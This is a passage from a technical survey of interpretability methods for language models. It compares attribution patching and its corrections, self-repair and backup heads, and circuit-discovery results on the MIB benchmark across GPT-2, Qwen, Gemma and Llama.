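*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching. During the backward pass, it treats certain parts of the network as constants, including the divisor in layer normalisation and part of the activation function in each MLP layer.

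The activation function in GPT-2, GELU, multiplies its input a by Φ(a), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with a. At a = 1, the output is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083. RelP holds Φ(1) fixed and so uses 0.841 as the slope. For a patch from 1 to 0, the true change is −0.841, the ordinary gradient gives −1.083 and RelP gives −0.841. For a patch from 1 to −1, the true change is −1.00, the gradient gives −2.17 and RelP gives −1.68. RelP is closer in both cases, but it is exact only when the patch sets the input to zero.

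Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects, in that order.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
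| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates have almost no correlation with the true effects (0.006), while RelP's correlation is 0.956. Attribution patching also does badly on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small but does better in GPT-2 Medium than in either, so size alone does not explain the failure. For attention outputs, however, it gets worse with size in all three families with more than one model. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, it is poor for every kind of component, and RelP recovers only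 part of the lost accuracy.

These are the clearest signs that the shortcut may become less accurate in larger models, but they come from one task and from coarse components, which Kramár and colleagues were less sure about. A correlation can also depend on a few very large effects, and the results include only one model of Qwen2-7B's size. Still, anyone patching whole layers in a model of 7 billion parameters or more has reason to check the estimates before relying on them.

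### A general account of the error

Each of these repairs deals with particular sources of error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask instead how large the error is for a given component, whatever its source. If a patch changes an activation a by δ, the exact effect on the metric M is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. The second term contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation, and corresponds to the missing 2 in the first example. The remainder Φ(δ) (unrelated to the Φ in GELU) is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path. Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points on each path and found that the bound held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma 2 2B.

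H describes how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is easy to compute, but it was a poor approximation of H in three models. The network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

Zhang and Wang turn the second-order term into a reliability score:

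R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

The score is the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. In the first example it is 2/2 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. When the estimate is exactly zero, they count the score as infinite. This rule flags the min(a, 1) example, although the second-order term is zero there and cannot correct the estimate.

The Hessian-vector-product (HVP) correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the original estimate. It needs only the product Hδ, not the full matrix H, which would be impractical to compute. A first backward pass computes the gradient, and a second differentiates the gradient's dot product with δ to get Hδ.

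One correction may not be enough for a large patch. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the sigmoid example, the true change is −0.995, but the plain estimate is −0.030, with a reliability score of about 6. A single correction gives only −0.206, while five steps give −0.991.

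Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a procedure they call Screen–Flag–Fix:

1. *Screen* all components with attribution patching.
2. *Flag* those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.
3. *Fix* the flagged estimates with the HVP correction.

On GPT-2 Small's IOI task, correcting only the estimates flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. The score is useful for detecting bad estimates but produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

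In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, attribution patching underestimates the effect of L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero), a head that helps detect the repeated name. Exact patching gives an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a 26-head circuit chosen by this ranking would omit it. The procedure flags the head because its reliability score is 1.32, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to twelfth.

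The five-step correction saves compute at scale by calculating one Hessian-vector product for all components together. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for both the correction and ten-step per-head integrated gradients, yet they ran only the correction on Llama 3.1 8B because integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Strictly, the shared product also includes cross-terms, the extra effects of changing two components at once, which do not belong in the correction for a single component.

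### Error by model and task

Zhang and Wang measured the error of plain attribution patching on attention heads in six models. For each prompt they took the five heads with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates, and divided by the range of the exact effects.

| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.07% | 44.06% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 35.68% | 68.65% |
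| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | – | 41.57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.53% | 7.41% | 51.71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.78% | 19.51% | 53.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 60.82% |

In this table, the error varies much more with the task than with the model's size. Llama 3.1 8B has more than sixty times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but their errors on IOI differ by less than two percentage points. In every model tested on both tasks, the error on factual recall is more than twice the error on IOI.

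Fewer comparisons exist within a single model family. On factual recall, the error rises from 52% in Gemma 2 2B to 61% in Gemma 2 9B. For MLP neurons patched before their activation function, the median error is 35.2% in Pythia-410M and 35.4% in Pythia-2.8B. Both results are compatible with a modest effect of model size.

The table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the perturbation, because the IOI counterfactuals swap names, while those for the other two tasks put a random token in the third position. But changing the perturbation alone clearly changes the error. In Gemma 2 2B, the median error over all heads was 7.4% with random tokens, 16.1% with activations from another prompt and 18.3% with zero ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it was 4.9% with activations from another prompt and 13.2% with zero ablation.

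The kind of component matters at least as much. In Pythia-410M, the median error for the same neurons is 35.2% before the activation function but 4.3% after it, because the patch no longer passes through that nonlinear function. For the full residual stream, the median error is 45.4%. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the error by choosing where to patch.

The second-order correction worked well on IOI, including in the largest model tested. One step reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.78% to 8.42%, and five steps reduced it to 3.54%. In Pythia-410M, one of the smaller models, a single step overshot and raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, but five steps reduced it to 18.03%.

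On factual recall, the correction hardly helped. Five steps reduced the error from 53.19% to 48.69% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 60.82% to 56.93% in Gemma 2 9B. Per-head integrated gradients did no better in the smaller models, leaving an error of 63.91% in Pythia-410M. That method's estimates should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on IOI in Pythia-410M its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. The remaining error might come from very abrupt changes along the path, limited numerical precision, or a mismatch between the estimates and the exact measurements. The results do not show which, so curvature may not explain all the error on factual recall.

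Large numerical errors do not always mean a poor ranking of heads. Kendall's τ compares the order of all heads after averaging over prompts, and is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For attribution patching, it is 0.72 on factual recall in Gemma 2 2B, where the error on the top heads is 52%. It is only 0.35 on IOI in Pythia-410M and 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the errors are about 20%. Those two models also have the most heads to rank, 384 and 1,024.

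The largest model tested has 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Most of the tests change a single token, but the correction also roughly halved the error when Zhang and Wang replaced whole landmark names in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M. No task was tested on all six models, and Gemma's greater-than result is hard to compare with the others because its tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task relies on. All six are dense transformers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can change which experts the router selects, causing a sudden jump that neither slope nor curvature predicts. A follow-up method, Guided-AP, instead learns its corrections from a few exact measurements.

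### Why GIM does worse on single heads

GIM has a higher error on the top five heads than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 model and task combinations where Zhang and Wang ran it. On factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, it raises the error from 53% to 71% and lowers the share of the true top five heads found from 46% to 24%. GIM did reduce the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M, from 4.4% to 2.6%, so the added error is concentrated in the most important heads.

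A likely explanation is that the tests compare GIM with a quantity it does not estimate. Zhang and Wang's reference is the effect of patching one head alone. In the example with two interchangeable positions, changing one attention score has no effect, but changing both has a large effect. GIM is meant to credit both scores, and this counts as an error when the reference is the effect of changing a single component. Halving the gradient at every product can also distort the estimate for a component that acts through only one of the two factors.

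A faithfulness test ablates thousands of edges together, so their joint effect is what matters. Edin and colleagues ran GIM on the MIB benchmark, whose CPR score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. GIM averaged 2.13 over eleven model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, which measures how far the curve lies from perfect faithfulness, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07. Circuits score higher on CPR when they outperform the full model by leaving out harmful components. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may lead on CPR because it separates helpful components from harmful ones, a distinction that CMD does not measure.

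The multi-step HVP correction is far more accurate than GIM on single heads, but its CPR is never higher than GIM's in the six MIB settings with scores for both. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, its CPR is 2.15 and GIM's is 3.54. EAP-IG, which also moves many components at once, reaches 3.29 there in Zhang and Wang's own run. On CMD, GIM does better in some of the six settings and the correction does better in others, so better estimates of single-component effects do not reliably produce more faithful circuits.

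## Is exact patching a sound reference in larger models?

Researchers judge gradient estimates by how closely they match exact patching. They usually treat a component's exact patching effect as a measure of its importance, but the effect can greatly understate that importance if other components compensate for the missing one. This compensation, called self-repair, occurs in several model families and in models of up to 12 billion parameters, so exact scores can mislead in large models as they do in GPT-2 Small. However, the most direct test of how model size affects self-repair found that it weakened as models grew.

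### Two heads that can each supply the answer

In an invented example, head A adds 3.0 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and a later head B adds 0.2, for a total of 3.2. If we remove A's output, B adds 2.8 instead.

- Ablating A leaves 2.8, so A scores 0.4.
- Ablating B leaves 3.0, so B scores 0.2.
- Ablating both leaves nothing, a loss of 3.2.

The two heads' individual scores add up to 0.6, less than a fifth of their joint effect. A third head that added 0.5 logits and had no backup would rank above both. A gradient method that matched exact patching would reproduce this ranking.

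A's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to the logits, is 3.0. The loss is only 0.4, so self-repair made up the other 2.6.

The name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit behave much like this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

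### Self-repair in other models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the top answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

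Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so self-repair in that model must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on ordinary text. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family and size tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and the ablation sometimes improved the model's prediction. Rushing and Nanda did not measure whether self-repair gets stronger or weaker with size.

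Some of this repair requires no backup component. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final layer normalisation (LayerNorm, or a close variant) divides by a smaller number and amplifies the other components. If ablation reduces the divisor by a factor of 1.02, a lead of 10 logits becomes 10.2, offsetting 0.2 logits of damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. They present this as a rough indication, and elsewhere give 30% as LayerNorm's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

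They also traced part of the repair to a small number of MLP neurons that normally oppose the ablated head and oppose it less once it is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the opposite signal (λ = −1). They found that the contribution of most downstream components followed a straight line:

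contribution = own + γλ

A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 (invented figures) contributes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. It appears to switch on in response to the damage, but it follows the same rule throughout. Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and the slope was negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ among other components.

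On this account, zero and mean ablation set λ to a different value on each prompt, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They swapped in values from matched prompts, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way ablation tends to.

Opposition between components also differs by family. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of adjacent layers using cosine similarity, which is negative when two vectors point in opposing directions. The similarity averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed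 with it. Ablating a layer in a Llama model therefore also removes some of the correction that would have followed. Researchers who developed their methods on GPT-2 would not have encountered this pattern.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can tolerate a lot of self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so halving their scores would still leave them near the top. Circuit discovery is more likely to miss borderline components and any whose effect other components restore completely.

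### Components that matter only together

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that testing causes one at a time fails whenever an effect has more than one sufficient cause. If two rocks hit a bottle at once and either would have broken it, removing one would not save the bottle, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, one rock arrives first, and the second would have broken the bottle only if the first had missed. GPT-2 Small's backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller noted that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been shown in large language models, where the effects of components that act in the same direction usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect.

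Testing every combination would solve the problem, but their number grows too quickly. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads, while Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

Patching in both directions takes much less computation. In the two-head example, putting A's counterfactual output into the clean run gives a score of 0.4. If both heads write nothing on the counterfactual input and the logit difference is zero, putting A's clean output into that run gives a score of 3.0. Both scores are exact. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* identifies the gap between them, here 0.4 − 3.0 = −2.6, as an interaction, which is the extent to which a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

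The patching direction can considerably change how heads are ranked. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the two directions is 0.92 when the counterfactual swaps the names, but 0.51 when it uses three unrelated names. It falls to 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 Medium and to 0.10 on greater-than in GPT-2 XL. A gradient method could therefore match exact patching well in one direction and poorly in the other. This problem is easy to miss in compiled Tracr models, because 99 of the 129 programs checked have essentially no interactions.

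Patching in both directions would still miss head B. Its clean output is only 0.2 logits, so putting that output into the counterfactual run restores only 0.2. Similarly, Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component may have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. To tell them apart, a researcher has to disable the main component first.

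Interactions between components also make it hard to predict the effect of removing a whole set. In GPT-2 Small, ablating all 144 heads lowers the IOI logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit does. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, in small models trained on algorithmic tasks, ablating a group of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from ablating each one alone.

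### Methods that test components together

ACDC and learned masks evaluate each edge while others are also missing, so they can detect some of what single scores miss. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analysed what happens at an OR gate, where any one of several inputs is enough. They assumed the usual direction, with counterfactual activations going into a clean run:

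- *Gradient estimates* such as EAP find none of the inputs, because changing any one of them has almost no effect.
- *ACDC* keeps only one of them, as it did in the toy transformer with two interchangeable heads.
- *Learned masks* also keep only some of the inputs, because their training rewards small circuits.

A faithfulness test does not detect the omission, because one working input is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore run a discovery method in both directions and combine the circuits. Edges found only by patching clean activations into a counterfactual run belong to OR gates, while edges found only in the usual direction belong to AND gates, which need all their inputs. This method recovers inputs that are active at the same time, but it can still miss a dormant backup like head B.

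Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find dormant backups. It measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of main heads removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0.2 to 2.8. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. Holding the normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling of the residual stream did not produce the result.

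The method takes only two forward passes per head for each prompt, plus two shared ones, but it requires already knowing the main heads. The evidence from other models is also weaker. In eight models from six other families, Gong and colleagues completed circuits of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. The heads they selected beat random heads in all eight models, but beat each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

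EAP-IG and GIM also reflect some joint effects, without needing a list of main heads. In the cases of compensating attention that Edin and colleagues identified, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. Missing joint effects might also help explain why exact edge patching did poorly on Qwen-2.5 in the MIB benchmark, but we can't conclude this from that result alone.

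### Does redundancy grow with size?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this directly on IOI in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. Removing the same number of heads would have damaged each model by a different amount, so they adjusted the ablation to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution in every model. They then measured how much of that loss reached the output.

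| Model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share restored | Loss with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% | 0.078 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% | −0.125 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% | 0.354 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% | 1.316 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% | 0.675 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% | 0.878 |

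The three smaller models recovered all of the logit difference they lost to the ablation, and slightly more. The three larger models recovered less than half. On this task, ablation therefore understates the heads' contribution much more in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-12B.

Part of the reason is that heads that suppress the predicted name have a larger effect in smaller models. They lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact Pythia-410M, but by only 0.2 in Pythia-12B. In Pythia-410M, these heads suppress the name less once the retrieval heads are removed, which partly offsets the removal.

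Larger models still have backup heads. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues froze these heads at their normal outputs, the loss increased at every model size, by about 0.30 logits in Pythia-12B. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive backup response in Pythia-12B, compared with nine in Pythia-410M. Pythia-12B has nearly four times as many heads overall, so the backups make up about 2% of the total in both models. A researcher looking for the complete circuit would still have more backup heads to find in the larger model.

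The trend also appears when the damage comes from storing the retrieval heads' weights at low precision. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B. In Meta's older OPT family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion. But when Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed half the heads at random, they found no steady trend in repair.

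These results are a reason not to assume that redundancy grows with size, but they come from one task and one trained model at each size. The Pythia results also change abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than declining steadily. Other choices may matter as much as size. When McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss, whereas Pythia-6.9B restored 32% when retrieval heads were removed on IOI. Disagreement between the two patching directions does not rise steadily with size either, since on IOI it was greatest in GPT-2 Medium, one of the smaller models tested. None of these self-repair measurements covers models above 12 billion parameters, and Ahmad and colleagues tested only one size from each of the newer families.

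## Do methods that work on GPT-2 work on Llama, Gemma and Qwen?

Researchers have to test faithfulness directly in each new model, because neither exact patching scores nor accurate estimates of them guarantee a faithful circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests many methods on the same tasks in four models from different families. EAP-IG, the strongest established method overall, finds IOI circuits that are about as faithful in Llama, Gemma and Qwen as in GPT-2 Small, but it does less well on multiple-choice science questions in Llama. Two other methods did almost perfectly on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen.

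### The models and tasks

The four models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The circuit half of the benchmark uses four tasks:

- *IOI*, as in the earlier work on GPT-2.
- *Arithmetic*, meaning addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- *Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA)*, with questions that contain their own answer. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and offers four lettered options.
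- *ARC*, a set of grade-school science questions with four options each, divided into Easy and Challenge.

Mueller and colleagues focus on model-task pairs where the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly, although Llama's 71% on IOI falls just short. As a result, GPT-2 Small appears only on IOI, and only Llama appears on ARC Challenge.

Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual, so differences between methods cannot come from the choice of counterfactual. The metric is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for the counterfactual. Researchers find circuits on a training set and can upload them for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private test set contains names and objects absent from the training set. IOI has 10,000 training prompts, while MCQA has 110 and only 50 prompts in each of its test sets.

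### Two scores for a curve

MIB plots faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the full model, and summarises the curve with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly.

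An invented curve with five sizes shows the calculation:

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness f | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For each interval, multiply its width by the average distance at its two ends, then add the results:

CMD = 0.009 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

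Replacing the distance with f in the same sum gives a CPR of 1.06. An f above 1 raises CPR but worsens CMD.

Because the horizontal axis is linear, half of it covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges. Random circuits reproduce none of the model's behavior until they contain most of its edges. If f is 0 up to 50% and then rises in a straight line to 1, CMD is 0.75, which is what random circuits score on GPT-2. Very small circuits hardly affect the score. At the circuit sizes MIB uses, a method whose circuits reproduce nothing at 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.01.

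The same percentage also means very different numbers of edges in different models. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B has about 180,000 and Llama-3.1 8B about 1.6 million, counted the same way. One per cent is therefore about 325 edges in GPT-2 Small and 16,000 in Llama, and 16,000 is far too many for a person to examine one by one.

CPR and CMD usually describe different circuits. MIB ranks edges by signed scores for CPR, which keeps out components that work against the right answer, and by absolute scores for CMD, so EAP-IG can have a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small. A single curve that stayed within 0.03 of 1 on average could not have an area of 1.85.

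### EAP-IG across the four models

The table shows the baseline CMD figures that Arad and colleagues report for the gradient methods. EAP-IG-inputs is Hanna and colleagues' original version, and EAP-IG-activations blends activations inside the model instead of token embeddings.

| Task | Model | Random | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
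| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| MCQA | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC Easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
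| ARC Easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

On IOI, EAP-IG-inputs does as well in Llama as in GPT-2 Small, even though Llama is larger. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports similar results for the method in other models, including Llama 3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B, with CMDs of 0.00 to 0.05 on IOI, MCQA and a task about capital cities.

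The score of 0.22 on ARC Challenge is much worse, but MIB tests no other model on that task, so we can't tell whether the task or the model is responsible. Gemma and Llama can be partly compared on two other tasks. EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.06 on MCQA and 0.04 on ARC Easy in Gemma, against 0.14 and 0.11 in Llama. Model size or family could equally explain the difference, since MIB has only one model from each family. The MCQA scores also depend on very few prompts, and Llama isn't worse on every task, since it has the lowest score of all on IOI.

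All of these methods found their circuits using counterfactual activations, and MIB tests them with counterfactual ablation. When EAP uses average activations for discovery instead, its CMD on IOI rises from 0.03 to 0.29 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.01 to 0.04 in Llama. The good scores therefore apply to circuits tested with the same kind of ablation used to find them.

The largest model in MIB has 8 billion parameters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in models up to Gemma-2 9B. They built circuits out of single MLP neurons, which are much finer units than MIB's. In Llama-3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the behaviour. Circuits of neurons, which sit inside the MLP layer, were about a hundred times smaller than circuits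 built from the coordinates of the layer's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that individual output coordinates lack. The two Gemma models they tested showed the same pattern. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so these results don't address the difficulty with ARC.

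### Methods that did well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the established methods and a newer one, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), have almost the same CMD scores. In Qwen-2.5, their CMD scores on the same task range from 0.02 to 0.57. Each cell in the next table gives CMD, then CPR.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
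| IPE | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |

Exact edge patching performs best on GPT-2, where it has the highest CPR and ties for the lowest CMD. On Qwen, EAP-IG beats it on both scores and both tasks, and takes much less compute. Qwen has more than five times as many edges to patch as GPT-2 Small, and Mueller and colleagues used a smaller sample of prompts for exact patching on it. They offer the smaller sample as an explanation for the method's poor result.

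Small samples can distort edge scores. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten resamplings of the training data and found that 9.1% of edges changed sign between resamplings for IOI in GPT-2 Small, and 6.5% for MCQA in Qwen. But showing that sampling is the cause would require a run on Qwen with the full sample. Patching one edge at a time also misses joint effects, however many prompts are used. Mueller and colleagues did not run exact edge patching on Gemma or Llama because it required too much compute.

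Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the logits instead of single edges. Patching an edge from node a to node b changes b's output, and every later component that reads from b then responds. IPE passes the change along one path only. For a path from a through b and c to the logits, the steps are:

1. Subtract a's output from b's input, and recompute b. Call the change in b's output Δb.
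2. Add Δb to c's input but to nothing else, and recompute c. Call the change in c's output Δc.
3. Add Δc to the final residual stream and measure the change in the logits.

In the counterfactual version, the first step replaces a's output with its counterfactual output instead of removing it. To avoid testing every path, IPE starts at the logits, extends paths backwards one node at a time, and drops any partial path whose effect is below a threshold. In GPT-2 Small, this search recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the hand-found IOI circuit.

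Brunello and colleagues suspect that IPE found too few edges in Qwen because a deeper model has many more candidate paths. In each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or none, and then through the MLP or past it. That gives roughly 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷, in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads per layer. Qwen-2.5 0.5B has 24 layers with 14 heads per layer, which gives roughly 30²⁴ paths, or about 3 × 10³⁵. They chose their threshold from experiments on GPT-2, and they expect that Qwen needs a lower one or a larger search budget. They haven't shown that a longer search would fix the problem, and it would add to the method's already heavy use of compute. MIB also accepts scores only for edges, so they had to add up the scores of all the paths through each edge, which discards some of what the method measured.

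Plain EAP's failure in Qwen is easier to overlook because its CMD of 0.15 on IOI is fairly good. Its CPR of 0.26, however, is no better than that of random circuits. Choosing edges by absolute score gives a reasonably faithful circuit, but choosing those with the highest positive scores does not, possibly because EAP gives the wrong sign to some edges that the task needs.

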